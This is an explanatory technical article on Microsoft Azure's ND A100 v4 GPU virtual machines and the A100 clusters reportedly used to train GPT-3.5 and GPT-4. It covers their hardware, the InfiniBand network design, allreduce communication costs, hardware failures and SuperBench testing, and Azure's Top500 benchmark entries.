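# Azure ND A100 v4 and the A100 clusters that trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

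## The eight-GPU virtual machine and where it came from

The ND A100 v4 is a virtual machine that Microsoft rents out through Azure, its cloud computing service. It contains eight A100s, the data-center GPU that NVIDIA released in 2020. Each GPU has its own link to a fast network, so a customer can join many of these machines into one large computer for training AI models. Microsoft made it generally available in June 2021. In the same years, Microsoft built supercomputers in Azure that only OpenAI could use. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them, reportedly also using A100s. The ND A100 v4 and the OpenAI clusters share a history, but they are different systems, so figures for one may not apply to the other.

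A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit neural networks, which mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers. A virtual machine, or VM, is a rented computer defined in software. Cloud companies often divide one physical server into several VMs for different customers, but an ND A100 v4 VM gets all eight GPUs of its server. A training cluster is a set of such servers connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on a single model.

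### Why one GPU is not enough

The first limit in training a large language model is memory. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI unveiled in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they take up 350 GB, while an A100 in the original ND A100 v4 holds 40 GB. Training takes much more memory than the parameters alone. A common method, 16-bit arithmetic with the Adam optimizer, keeps about 16 bytes per parameter: the parameter, the correction just computed for it, a more precise copy of it, and two running averages. For a model of GPT-3's size, that comes to 2.8 TB, enough to fill 70 of the 40 GB GPUs before counting intermediate results.

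OpenAI estimated that training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single one would need about 32 years even at that peak rate, which no real training run sustains. A thousand of them would need about twelve days at the same rate.

In May 2020, Microsoft described two ways to divide the work of training a model. In model parallelism, engineers put different layers of the model on different machines. In data parallelism, they give each of several copies of the model its own batch of the training data, and periodically average the copies into one model. Real training runs combine the two. Both require the GPUs to keep exchanging results, and a GPU waiting for data from another does no useful work, so the network figures below matter about as much as the chips.

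### The GPT-3 supercomputer of 2020

That description came with Microsoft's announcement at Build, its developer conference, that it had built a supercomputer in Azure "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". The machine had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores, and 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of network connectivity for each GPU server. A few months later, in its first post on the ND A100 v4, Microsoft added that OpenAI had used the supercomputer for GPT-3.

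Microsoft did not name the GPU in 2020. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said at Build 2024 that the system had 10,000 V100s, NVIDIA's data-center GPU from 2017. Microsoft also ranked the machine among the world's five fastest publicly disclosed supercomputers, but this was its own comparison, and it never submitted a result to the Top500, the public ranking of supercomputers.

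The CPU count is oddly high, at more than 28 cores per GPU, compared with five in Azure's rentable V100 machine. Most of those cores were probably in servers without GPUs, though Microsoft has not said so.

That rentable machine was the NDv2, the direct predecessor of the ND A100 v4. It had eight V100s with 32 GB each, 40 Intel CPU cores and a 100 Gb/s connection over InfiniBand, a low-latency network used between servers in supercomputers, according to Microsoft's *'ND' sub-family GPU accelerated virtual machine size series*, an overview in the Azure documentation. In May 2020, Microsoft told customers that they could rent "the same set of AI accelerators and networks" as OpenAI had. They could rent the same kind of hardware, but apparently not the same amount. According to the published figures, a server in the OpenAI system had four times the network bandwidth of an NDv2.

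### From preview to general sale

The ND A100 v4 more than closed that gap, with 1,600 Gb/s per VM. Microsoft first offered it in August 2020 as a preview, a trial before general sale, and asked interested customers to contact their account team. A wider preview with open sign-up followed on November 17, 2020, during the supercomputing conference SC20 (Finder, 2020, *Azure Announces Public Availability of ND A100 v4 AI Supercomputing Instances (Preview)*). The VM became generally available in June 2021, starting in four Azure regions (groups of data centers): East US, West US 2, South Central US and West Europe. The NDm A100 v4, the version with 80 GB GPUs, went on sale in November 2021, and Microsoft's announcement named OpenAI and Meta among the customers using both versions.

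### Inside one virtual machine

The eight A100s do nearly all the arithmetic. Each has 40 GB of HBM2, a fast type of memory that sits beside the processor, so one VM has 320 GB of GPU memory.

NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs in the same server, links the eight GPUs through switch chips, so any GPU can reach any other directly. Microsoft put its speed at more than 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's figure of 600 for the A100 counts both directions, so each GPU can send about 300 gigabytes per second to the others. Each GPU's InfiniBand link, at 200 Gb/s, carries 25 gigabytes per second each way. Bandwidth is therefore roughly twelve times higher inside the VM than out of it, and engineers who split a model across GPUs try to keep the heaviest communication within one server.

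The host is an ordinary server with 900 GB of main memory and 96 physical cores, or 12 per GPU. The cores belong to AMD's EPYC 7V12, a processor from the generation code-named Rome. They load and prepare training data, run the operating system and issue work to the GPUs.

PCI Express (PCIe) connects the processors, GPUs and network cards. The ND A100 v4 uses fourth-generation PCIe, which is twice as fast as the third generation. A full-width third-generation slot carries about 16 gigabytes per second each way, less than the 25 that a 200 Gb/s InfiniBand card can deliver, so the older standard would have slowed all eight network links.

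The virtual machine has a local solid-state disk for temporary files. Finder listed it as 6.4 TB and Microsoft's table at general availability listed it as 6,500 GB, while Microsoft's *ND A100 v4-series*, the reference page for customers, lists 6,000 GiB. These sizes are nearly the same, since a GiB is 1,024³ bytes, about 7 percent more than a GB, which makes 6,000 GiB equal to 6,442 GB.

The machine connects to two separate networks. The ordinary Azure network carries storage traffic, logins and other routine server traffic. Microsoft advertised it at 40 Gb/s in both launch years, but a copy of the reference page from May 2024 lists a maximum of 24 Gb/s. The lower figure is the bandwidth that Azure allocates to the VM. The higher one may be the speed of the physical connection, but Microsoft does not explain the difference. The second network, InfiniBand, lets GPUs in different servers exchange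 data, and the machine has eight ports for it, one for each GPU.

The text of the reference page lists network bandwidth as "200 GB/s" per GPU and "1.6 TB/s" per VM, where the capital B means bytes. Both figures should be in bits, as the same page's feature list ("8 x 200 Gigabit HDR") makes clear, so the text overstates the bandwidth eightfold.

Azure also cannot move a running VM in this series to another server, as it can for many other sizes through live migration. Anyone training on these machines for days has to save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which it can restart after a failure.

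### The 40 GB and 80 GB versions

| | ND A100 v4 | NDm A100 v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size name | Standard_ND96asr_v4 | Standard_ND96amsr_A100_v4 |
| General availability | June 2021 | November 2021 |
| GPUs | 8 A100s, 40 GB each | 8 A100s, 80 GB each |
| Total GPU memory | 320 GB | 640 GB |
| CPU cores | 96 | 96 |
| Main memory | 900 GB | 1,900 GB |
| Local disk, as announced | 6,500 GB | 6,400 GB |
| InfiniBand | 8 × 200 Gb/s | 8 × 200 Gb/s |
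| Ordinary network, as announced | 40 Gb/s | 40 Gb/s |

In the size names, N marks a GPU machine, D marks one for deep learning, and 96 is the number of cores. The "a" stands for AMD, "m" for extra memory, "s" for premium storage and "r" for remote direct memory access, which lets network cards read and write memory without involving the processor. The reference page spells the smaller size Standard_ND96asr_A100_v4, but it is the same machine. Microsoft's overview of the ND family (July 2024 copy) lists only 900 GiB of main memory for the 80 GB version. This looks like an error carried over from the entry above it, since the launch announcement and Microsoft's reference page for the 80 GB series (July 2025 copy) both list 1,900.

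Doubling the GPU memory lets a model fit on fewer machines. Training a model of GPT-3's size takes 2.8 TB of memory, which requires at least nine machines with 40 GB GPUs but only five with 80 GB GPUs. With fewer servers holding each copy of the model, less traffic has to cross the slower network between them. In the November 2021 announcement, Microsoft's Turing team, which had just trained a 530-billion-parameter model with NVIDIA, also named larger models and fewer machines per model as the gains. The 80 GB GPU also reads its memory about 30 percent faster, which speeds up calculations limited by fetching data rather than by arithmetic. Microsoft said the larger main memory allows faster checkpointing and bigger datasets.

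### How much faster than the V100

Finder put the typical gain of an A100 over a V100 at 1.7 to 3.2 times, and Microsoft repeated the range in June 2021. In August 2020 the company had promised most customers a gain of "2x to 3x" with no engineering work. These are a vendor's figures, and Microsoft did not say in the announcements which programs produced them.

They are still believable. By NVIDIA's specifications, the 40 GB A100 reads memory about 1.7 times as fast as the V100 and has 2.5 times its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so most programs should run roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast. The speech recognition company Nuance reported finishing experiments in half the time they took on the NDv2, but this comes from a customer quotation in Microsoft's own announcement, and Microsoft had agreed to buy Nuance seven months earlier.

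Finder attributed the other advertised number, "up to 20x", to "layering" three features of the A100: new mixed-precision modes, sparsity, and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG).

Mixed precision means doing most of the arithmetic on shorter, less exact numbers and keeping longer ones only where accuracy requires it. The A100 introduced a format called TF32, which takes ordinary 32-bit numbers and multiplies them at reduced precision. Its sparsity feature doubles the chip's peak rate by skipping zeros in models where two of every four neighboring parameters are zero, but someone first has to produce a model with that pattern that still works well. MIG splits one GPU into as many as seven smaller ones, which helps a customer with many small jobs but not a training run that already fills thousands of whole GPUs.

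Microsoft did not show its arithmetic, but NVIDIA's peak rates give the same result. A V100 does 15.7 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers. An A100 does 156 trillion in TF32, and sparsity doubles this to 312 trillion, which is 19.9 times the V100's rate. The comparison therefore includes the A100's faster modes but leaves out the V100's fast 16-bit mode, which ran at 125 trillion operations a second. People training large models in 2020 were already using that mode, so for them peak speed rose by a factor of 2.5.

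### Availability and price in 2026

Microsoft still offers A100 machines for large-scale training. Its startup guide *AI on Azure*, published on October 30, 2026, lists "earlier A100 sizes" in the ND family, along with newer machines that have H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs.

The most recent explicit statements about retirement are from September 2025, when a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether the A100 machines would soon be retired (Naili (2025), in *Clarification Needed*). An outside expert replied that Microsoft had announced no retirement of the ND A100 v4, and a Microsoft moderator said the same of the A100 machines in general. Since then Microsoft has divided the life of its VM series into four stages, and only series in the third, "End of Life", have a retirement date. Blanco (2026), in *Azure VM*, listed some of those dates in October 2026, and neither A100 series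 is among them. By Blanco's count, Microsoft gave about three years' notice for general-purpose machines but about 17 months for the NVv3 and NVv4, which are graphics machines with GPUs.

On April 10, 2026, Holori's *Azure standard nd96asr Price* listed the 40 GB machine at $27.20 an hour in the East US region, or $3.40 per GPU. A three-year reservation lowered the price to $10.88. Spot capacity cost $5.98, but Azure can take it back at short notice, which makes it a poor fit for a large training run, where losing one machine can halt all the others.

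The 80 GB version has twice the GPU memory and costs about a fifth more, at $32.77 an hour in East US, according to a June 2026 copy of CloudPrice's *Standard_ND96amsr_A100_v4*. That page listed it in 29 regions, while the 40 GB version was down to six in a copy of CloudPrice's *Standard_ND96asr_v4* from the same month. Location can affect the price more than the choice of version, since the most expensive region charged $65.54 an hour for the 80 GB version, double the East US rate.

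## How the InfiniBand network connects thousands of GPUs

Training repeats a short cycle called a step many thousands of times. In each step, every GPU runs its part of the model on its part of a batch of text and computes gradients, the corrections to the parameters. The GPUs then add up their gradients and each receives the total, an operation called an allreduce. One slow link delays every GPU in the job because, as Nidhi Chappell, Microsoft's head of product for Azure high-performance computing and AI, explained in a 2023 Microsoft article, the GPUs cannot start the next chunk of computation until this exchange finishes.

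On ND A100 v4 machines, the allreduce can run in three stages. First, the eight GPUs in each VM combine their gradients over NVLink, so that each GPU holds the VM's total for one eighth of the gradient values. Each GPU then uses its own InfiniBand link to combine that eighth with its counterparts in the other VMs. Finally, the GPUs in each VM share the finished eighths over NVLink. Most training programs leave the details to NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, which uses both NVLink and GPUDirect RDMA.

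GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Without it, the server would copy outgoing data from the GPU into main memory, and the card would read it from there. Incoming data would take the same route in reverse. At full speed, the eight cards together send 200 GB/s and receive 200 GB/s. Each byte would be written to main memory once and read once, for a total of 800 GB/s of memory traffic. The server's two AMD processors can move at most about 410 GB/s to and from memory, so the network would run at roughly half speed.

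Microsoft says Azure automatically configures the InfiniBand links between VMs in the same scale set, a group of VMs that it manages together. Finder also promised in 2020 that any GPU could communicate with any other in jobs using thousands of GPUs, and that schedulers would not need to know which VMs were near each other in the network.

Each VM's 1.6 Tb/s of InfiniBand bandwidth equals 200 GB/s in each direction. Azure's reference page mistakenly gives the figure as "1.6 TB/s", as does a quotation from Meta's vice president of AI in Microsoft's *Meta selects Azure as strategic cloud provider to advance AI innovation*.

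### What an allreduce costs

In the simplest allreduce, every machine sends its full data to every other machine. With 100 machines holding 10 GB of gradients each, every machine would send 990 GB, which would take about five seconds at 200 GB/s.

A ring is much more efficient. Suppose four machines each cut their gradients into four pieces. In every turn, each machine sends one piece to its right-hand neighbor and adds the piece arriving from the left to its own copy. After three turns, each machine holds one piece that includes all four contributions. In three more turns, the machines pass these finished pieces around the ring until each machine has all four. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) describes the same two phases in NVIDIA's library.

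With N machines there are 2(N−1) turns, and each machine sends 1/N of the data per turn. For S bytes of data, each machine therefore sends about 2(N−1)/N × S bytes in total, a formula *The Life of a Token* (2026) also gives. For large N this is close to 2S, so adding machines barely increases the amount each one sends.

In an idealized case with S = 10 GB, each VM sends about 20 GB. This takes 0.1 seconds over eight links, but would take 0.8 seconds if the eight GPUs shared a single 200 Gb/s link. The NVLink stages add about 0.06 seconds in either case.

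Those fractions of a second matter less the longer the GPUs compute between exchanges. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model of GPT-3's size, on 992 A100s with batches of two million tokens (pieces of text). Each GPU reached up to 147 trillion operations a second. At about six operations per parameter per token, the arithmetic for one step would take at least 14 seconds.

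If engineers use ten times as many GPUs and keep the batch the same, the arithmetic time shrinks to about 1.4 seconds, but the allreduce time does not shrink. If 16 VMs hold each copy of the model, each VM has about 22 GB of gradients to combine, which takes 0.22 seconds over eight links and 1.75 seconds over one. With a single link, the GPUs would spend longer communicating than computing. Training software can hide some of the communication time by sending the first gradients while the GPUs are still computing the rest, but it cannot hide all of an exchange that takes longer than the computation.

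The formula also leaves out latency. A ring of 1,000 machines needs 1,998 turns, one after another, and each adds a small delay. For smaller amounts of data, software often uses a tree instead, which needs far fewer turns.

### The fat tree and its limit

No InfiniBand switch has thousands of ports, so engineers connect many switches in layers. In a fat tree, each switch in the bottom layer uses half its ports for servers and half for links to the layer above, so it has as much bandwidth going up as coming in from below. The same is true in the next layer.

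*A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture* (Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat, 2008) shows that three layers of switches with k ports each can connect k³/4 endpoints. The paper's design uses Ethernet, but the count is the same for InfiniBand. The 200 Gb/s switch that Mellanox (2020), NVIDIA's networking company, sold for this generation has 40 ports. Twenty bottom-layer switches with 20 endpoints each form a group of 400, and the top layer can join 40 groups, for a total of 16,000 endpoints. Each GPU has its own link, so the network can connect 2,000 ND A100 v4 machines with eight GPUs each. It would need 2,000 switches. Two layers of the same switches can connect only 800 GPUs.

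Such a network is called "non-blocking" because, for any pattern of traffic, some choice of routes gives every endpoint its full bandwidth. The switches still have to choose those routes. If too many flows take the same link, those flows slow down even if other links are idle.

A cluster of 20,000 or more A100s is too large for a non-blocking three-layer network of these switches. A fourth layer would raise the limit to 320,000 endpoints but would require many more switches and cables. Splitter cables turn each switch's 40 ports into 80, which raises the three-layer limit to 128,000 endpoints but halves the speed of each link to 100 Gb/s.

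The remaining option is oversubscription, which means installing less bandwidth between groups than the servers could use. At 5:1, servers get only a fifth of their bandwidth under the worst traffic patterns. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, wrote that nobody builds a full fat tree for large GPU clusters, and that companies instead build islands with full bandwidth inside and less between them. In their example, a Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, the links between eight islands were oversubscribed 7:1. Engineers can reduce the effect on training by keeping each copy of the model inside one island, so that mostly gradients cross the slower links.

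Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the layout of the OpenAI clusters, so it is unclear which of these methods they used. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study of hardware reliability, reported that the bottom switches in Azure's A100 clusters generally have more upward links than they need, as spares. Ports used for spare links cannot serve GPUs, so the practical limit is below 16,000 GPUs. Microsoft has since moved to other designs for its largest sites, and its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a single flat network for hundreds of thousands of newer GPUs.

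### How large the networks are

An InfiniBand domain is the set of servers that can reach each other over one InfiniBand network. At Build 2024, Russinovich said the scale of these domains was really the only difference between the supercomputers Microsoft builds for OpenAI and its public ones. Bisson, a technology journalist, quoted his figures, in which one domain covers the whole machine for OpenAI, "tens of thousands of servers", while public domains have 1,000 to 2,000 servers and 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs.

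The public figure is probably too high. Russinovich may have meant 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs rather than servers. Two layers of the 64-port switches that NVIDIA sold for the next generation, the H100, connect up to 2,048 GPUs. A third layer costs much more and helps only customers with very large training jobs. One of Russinovich's slides in *Inside Microsoft AI Hardware Innovation* also shows an InfiniBand network with two layers, though the drawing is simplified. Chappell gave a third number in an interview with The Next Platform, 4,000 GPUs in one public InfiniBand network.

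Some customers had larger networks of the rentable machines. In May 2022, Microsoft announced a dedicated cluster for Meta with 5,400 GPUs in 675 NDm A100 v4 VMs.

The OpenAI figure has a similar problem, because even 10,000 servers would hold 80,000 GPUs, several times the number reported for the GPT-4 cluster. In 2023, Chappell spoke of tens of thousands of GPUs, not servers. Russinovich may have been describing newer machines, or may have made the same mistake twice.

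### When one part fails

If one GPU stops, the others wait for its gradients and the whole job hangs. A broken network link has much the same effect, because each GPU has a single network card and no other path to the rest of the cluster. Engineers also tend to split each layer of a model across the GPUs in a server, so losing one GPU or link usually makes all eight GPUs unusable. Patel and Nishball made this point about H100 servers, but the ND A100 v4 also has one network card per GPU.

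OPT-175B's training gives an idea of how often this happened on Azure. Redmond Magazine's *Meta Taps Latest Azure Virtual Machines for AI Research* (2022) reported that Meta trained the model on the NDm A100 v4, and Microsoft confirmed in its announcement that Meta used Azure VMs with 80 GB A100s. At eight per VM, the 992 GPUs fill 124 VMs.

Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team removed more than 100 hosts from the run. Zhang and colleagues inferred from the difference that the job also restarted automatically more than 70 times. In a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

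*OPT-175B*, a web page on the run, dates it from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022 and estimates that the job ran for only 52 to 59 percent of that time. The estimate assumes that the GPUs ran at their best speed whenever they were working, so it counts every slow stretch as downtime. It also counts as downtime the work the team discarded when training became unstable and they returned to an earlier checkpoint. Xiong and colleagues cite 61,000 GPU hours affected by incidents, about two and a half days for the whole cluster. Hardware failures therefore probably explain only a small part of the missing time.

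A failure destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. Patel and Nishball say that training runs usually save one every 100 steps, so a failure can destroy up to 99 steps. With 14-second steps, that is 23 minutes of work on every GPU in the job.

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a failure, but each save takes time. For a model of GPT-3's size, a checkpoint holds up to about 2.5 TB. Split across 124 VMs, that is 20 GB each, which takes about seven seconds to send over Azure's ordinary network at 24 Gb/s, provided the storage system can accept data from all of them at once. Writing to the local disk avoids that bottleneck, but the copy may be lost if the machine fails.

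Waiting for a repair can take days, so the cluster's operators keep some servers switched on but idle, and swap one in when another fails. According to Patel and Nishball, most leading AI labs also let the spare copy its data directly from a working GPU that holds the same part of the model, so the job loses at most one step. At 25 GB/s, filling the memory of a 40 GB A100 would take 1.6 seconds. Microsoft's Project Forge scheduler detects failures and restarts jobs automatically.

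### Finding faulty machines before a job starts

Microsoft built SuperBench to find bad hardware before customers do. In Azure's A100 clusters, incidents occurred every 17.5 hours on average, and 38 percent took more than a day to resolve. Xiong and colleagues do not say how many machines the 17.5-hour average covers, so it can't be converted to a failure rate per VM.

Many of the faults were partial. The hardware still worked, but more slowly, and sometimes only under certain loads:

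- In a test network of 24 servers, more than half of the spare upward links on some switches were down, and several pairs of servers lost much of their allreduce bandwidth when all pairs communicated at once. Speeds returned to normal only after operators had at least half of the spares working on every switch involved.
- Some A100 VMs slowed down only when they computed and communicated at the same time, because the two kinds of traffic interfered in the GPU's cache. Separate tests of computing and communication showed nothing wrong.
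- Data centers in the tropics had 35 times as many defective InfiniBand links as those at higher latitudes, which the researchers put down to heat.

SuperBench has two main parts, the Selector and the Validator. The Selector estimates how likely each server is to have an incident, based on its running time and past failures. If the risk for a planned job is too high, it picks the tests that reduce the risk most per minute of testing. The Validator runs those tests and compares the results with a baseline for the same hardware. This baseline has to come from measurements of the machines themselves, because a chip's specifications don't include how fast a real program should run. A server whose results differ too much from the baseline goes for repair, and a healthy spare can take its place.

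Microsoft ran the full set of 24 benchmarks on more than 3,000 A100 VMs, with over 24,000 GPUs, during 90 days of cluster construction, and flagged 10.36 percent of the VMs as defective. The test that flagged the most, in which each InfiniBand card sends data to itself, caught 6.04 percent of all the VMs, so well over half of the defective ones had a problem at or near the network card. Tests of the connection between the processor and the GPU caught 2.03 percent, and trial runs of BERT, a small language model, caught 1.59 percent. Microsoft ran these tests before Azure handed the VMs to customers, so the results are little evidence of how often rented VMs broke.

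The study's most prominent result, a 22.6-fold increase in the time between incidents, comes from a simulation. Azure had used SuperBench on its A100 machines from the start, so it had no untested cloud machines for comparison. The researchers instead used four months of failure records from about 1,000 internal servers that had never run the tests, and simulated 30 days of jobs:

| Policy | Hours between incidents, per server | Hours of testing, per server |
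|---|---|---|
| No tests | 11.6 | 0 |
| All tests, every time | 236 | 100 |
| Tests chosen by the Selector | 262 | 8 |

The comparison between the last two rows is more convincing, because choosing tests carefully saved 92 percent of the testing time with no loss of reliability. The first row looks too pessimistic. In a real cluster described in the same paper, the average time between incidents on a server started at 719 hours and was still 152 hours by the twentieth incident. Incidents were counted differently in the two sets of records, but that hardly explains a discrepancy of more than tenfold.

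The simulation also favored testing. It assumed that the full set of tests catches every fault, and that repairs take a day and a half without testing but only an hour with it, because a spare is ready. The second assumption accounts for much of the reported 4.8-fold gain in the time servers were available for work, but a cloud provider could keep spares without running SuperBench.

Newer networks can route around some of the faults that would have stopped a job on A100 machines. Slides presented to the MVAPICH User Group in 2026 show a training run on 50,000 GPUs in which a faulty optical component repeatedly cut four network links. The run slowed by about 25 percent for roughly a minute and then recovered without a restart.

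## What the Top500 entries measured

The Top500 ranks supercomputers every June and November by their speed on one program, High-Performance Linpack (HPL). Five entries from 2021 were parts of Azure's A100 clusters. They show how fast more than a thousand of these GPUs could work together on a problem from scientific computing, which differs from AI training in several ways.

### What HPL computes

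HPL solves a system of n linear equations with n unknowns. It fills an n-by-n matrix with random 64-bit values, then subtracts multiples of some equations from others to eliminate the unknowns one by one. Students learn the same elimination method in school, on a much smaller scale.

On a cluster, HPL cuts the matrix into blocks and spreads them over the GPUs. In each round, some GPUs process a narrow strip of columns and send it to the rest. Every GPU then uses the strip to update its own blocks. These updates are matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs well, and they take most of the running time. At the end, HPL checks that the answer is accurate.

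The calculation takes about ⅔n³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed. The best speed an operator achieves is the system's Rmax, which decides its rank. The list also shows Rpeak, the hardware's theoretical maximum speed.

A larger matrix usually gives a higher score, because the arithmetic grows with n³ while the amount of data grows only with n². Operators therefore choose a matrix that nearly fills the memory. TOP500's *Voyager-EUS2* page lists 4,669,056 equations for Azure's fastest A100 entry. Solving them took about 6.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 38 minutes at the recorded speed.

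### Four entries with the same score

In June 2021, Azure took 26th to 29th place on the list. The entries were Pioneer-EUS, Pioneer-SCUS, Pioneer-WEU and Pioneer-WUS2, named after the four regions where the ND A100 v4 went on sale that month. Each scored 16.59 petaflops, or 16.59 quadrillion operations a second.

All four scores probably come from one run. In its launch announcement, Microsoft described a single HPL result of 16.59 petaflops, from 164 VMs on a cluster that was not yet open to customers. Microsoft said the result would rank in the top ten in Europe, "based on the region where the job was run". This suggests that the job ran in West Europe, the only European region of the four.

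Separate runs in four data centers would be unlikely to agree to four digits. The Pioneer entries also share a score of 0.456 petaflops on a different benchmark, HPCG, which would be unlikely too if the runs were separate. Identical scores for twin machines are common on the Top500. For example, the June 2026 list gives the same figures for Guru and Maru, two supercomputers at South Korea's weather agency (TOP500, 2026).

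The main evidence for four runs is a Microsoft blog post from November 2021, *Microsoft announces new NDm A100 v4 Public AI Supercomputers*, in which Raines (2021) wrote that each of the systems "delivered 16.59 petaflops". Raines could also have been loosely describing one result that stood for four identical systems. If so, three of the entries show that Azure had the same hardware in those regions, but not that anyone measured its speed there.

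### Voyager-EUS2 and the number of GPUs

Voyager-EUS2 entered the list in tenth place in November 2021, with 30.05 petaflops. It ran on the 80 GB version of the machine, the NDm A100 v4, in the East US 2 region.

News reports that month disagreed about how many places Azure had. Endicott, in *Microsoft Azure supercomputer pushes its way into the top 10*, correctly counted five: Voyager and the four Pioneer entries, which were by then in 32nd to 35th place. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Azure-Based Machine Ranked No. 10 in Supercomputing List* reported that Microsoft credited the 80 GB A100 with placing four of its machines. But the four Pioneer entries had 40 GB GPUs and only Voyager had the 80 GB version, so the article seems to have combined the two announcements.

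The Top500 lists a system's "cores" rather than its number of GPUs. This total includes both CPU cores and the processor units inside each GPU, as The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) explains. An A100 has 108 of these units, so a VM with 96 CPU cores and eight A100s counts as 960 cores. Each Pioneer entry has 157,440 cores, which equals 164 VMs, the number Microsoft gave. Voyager's 253,440 cores equal 264 VMs.

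| | Each Pioneer entry | Voyager-EUS2 |
|---|---|---|
| First listed | June 2021 | November 2021 |
| First rank | 26th to 29th | 10th |
| GPU memory | 40 GB | 80 GB |
| VMs | 164 | 264 |
| GPUs | 1,312 | 2,112 |
| Rmax | 16.59 petaflops | 30.05 petaflops |
| Rpeak | 24.56 petaflops | 39.53 petaflops |
| Rmax as a share of Rpeak | 68% | 76% |
| Speed per GPU (trillion operations a second) | 12.6 | 14.2 |

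The size of Voyager's matrix supports the GPU count. At eight bytes per number, the matrix takes 174 TB, or about 77 GiB on each of 2,112 GPUs. An "80 GB" A100 holds 80 GiB, so the matrix would just fit.

Memory is also the most likely reason Voyager was about 12 percent faster per GPU. With twice the memory, each GPU can hold a larger part of the matrix, so it does more arithmetic per byte it sends over the network. Other A100 systems show the same pattern. Among those ranked 101st to 200th in June 2026, the three listing 40 GB GPUs reached 64 to 69 percent of Rpeak, and the seven listing 80 GB GPUs reached 73 to 98 percent. Azure's figures are normal for the hardware, so running HPL in virtual machines does not seem to have slowed it much.

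These percentages are approximate. According to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), Rpeak is based on advertised clock speeds, but real chips can run faster or slower. For both Azure versions, Rpeak is 18.7 trillion operations a second per GPU, slightly below the 19.5 trillion that NVIDIA advertises. The Pioneer entries reached 65 percent of NVIDIA's figure, and Voyager reached 73 percent.

### Why the scores do not predict training speed

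HPL uses 64-bit numbers because scientific simulations often need that accuracy. Neural networks don't need it, so engineers usually train them with 16-bit numbers. An A100's peak speed is 16 times higher with 16-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones.

HPL-AI, a variant of HPL that the Top500 now calls HPL-MxP, does the elimination in lower precision, which gives a rough answer quickly. It then measures the error in 64-bit arithmetic, calculates a correction, and repeats these two steps until the answer is as accurate as HPL requires. Because it counts roughly the same number of operations as HPL, finishing sooner gives a higher score. Microsoft reported 142.8 petaflops on the same 164 VMs, 8.6 times the HPL result, and said this put the system among the five fastest on the HPL-AI list.

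HPCG goes to the other extreme. Its matrix consists mostly of zeros, as in many simulations of physical objects, so the GPUs do little arithmetic on each number they fetch and spend most of their time waiting for memory. The three scores for the Pioneer hardware differ by a factor of more than 300:

| Benchmark | Petaflops | Trillion operations a second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| HPCG | 0.456 | 0.35 |
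| HPL | 16.59 | 12.6 |
| HPL-AI | 142.8 | 109 |

Meta's OPT-175B training run reached at best 147 trillion operations a second per GPU, about ten times Voyager's per-GPU speed on HPL and a third more than the HPL-AI result. HPL-AI comes much closer to the training speed than HPL does because, like training, it relies on low-precision matrix multiplication, but it leaves out two things that matter a great deal in training.

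One difference between HPL and training is how the work grows with the cluster. HPL's operators can choose a bigger matrix when they add GPUs, which keeps each GPU busy between exchanges. Engineers training a model can also enlarge the batch of text in each step, but beyond some size the extra text improves the model less. If the batch stays fixed, the allreduce takes up a larger share of each step as GPUs are added, so a cluster can do well on HPL at a size where it would train a particular model inefficiently.

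The other is time, because a 38-minute HPL run has a good chance of finishing without a hardware failure, and if it doesn't, the operators can start again and submit the better result. OPT-175B's training run lasted two months and, counting downtime, averaged about 76 to 87 trillion operations a second per GPU, below the HPL-AI figure.

### Azure's rank since 2021

Voyager's score has stayed at 30.05 petaflops on every list, while its rank has fallen as faster systems arrived:

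| List | Rank |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10 |
| November 2022 | 14 |
| November 2023 | 23 |
| November 2024 | 42 |
| November 2025 | 63 |
| June 2026 | 78 |

The Pioneer entries ranked 129th to 132nd in June 2026. Some of the systems that overtook them were also Microsoft's, including Explorer, which uses AMD GPUs, and Eagle, which uses H100s and entered the list in third place in November 2023.

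Voyager probably fell only a little further on the November 2026 list, for which TOP500 (2026) counted just 27 new systems, a record low. TOP500 ranked a much slower machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California 297th, down from 277th. Most systems fast enough to overtake Voyager would also have pushed that machine down, so Voyager is unlikely to have lost many more than 20 places.

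The Top500 entries record tests from 2021, so they don't show what the clusters can do today. Microsoft rents out the machines it tested, so "Voyager" may not exist as a separate computer between tests.

### Where an OpenAI cluster might have ranked

The A100 entries also understate the size of Azure's public clusters. Microsoft said the 164 VMs were "only a fraction" of one of them, and Raines wrote that the Pioneer results came from part of the cluster.

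Microsoft never submitted a cluster it had built for OpenAI, so no HPL score exists for the machines that trained GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Microsoft's ranking of the GPT-3 machine among the world's top five supercomputers was reasonable. A V100 can do up to 7.8 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them have a peak of 78 petaflops. When Microsoft announced the machine in May 2020, the fifth-fastest system on the latest Top500 list had scored 23.5 petaflops. The GPT-3 machine could have matched that score at 30 percent of its GPUs' peak speed.

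At Voyager's speed per GPU, a cluster of 25,000 A100s, the number reported for GPT-4's training, would reach about 356 petaflops. In November 2021 that would have put it second, between Japan's Fugaku, with 442 petaflops, and the American Summit, with 149. This estimate is only an illustration, since nobody has published an HPL result for such a cluster.

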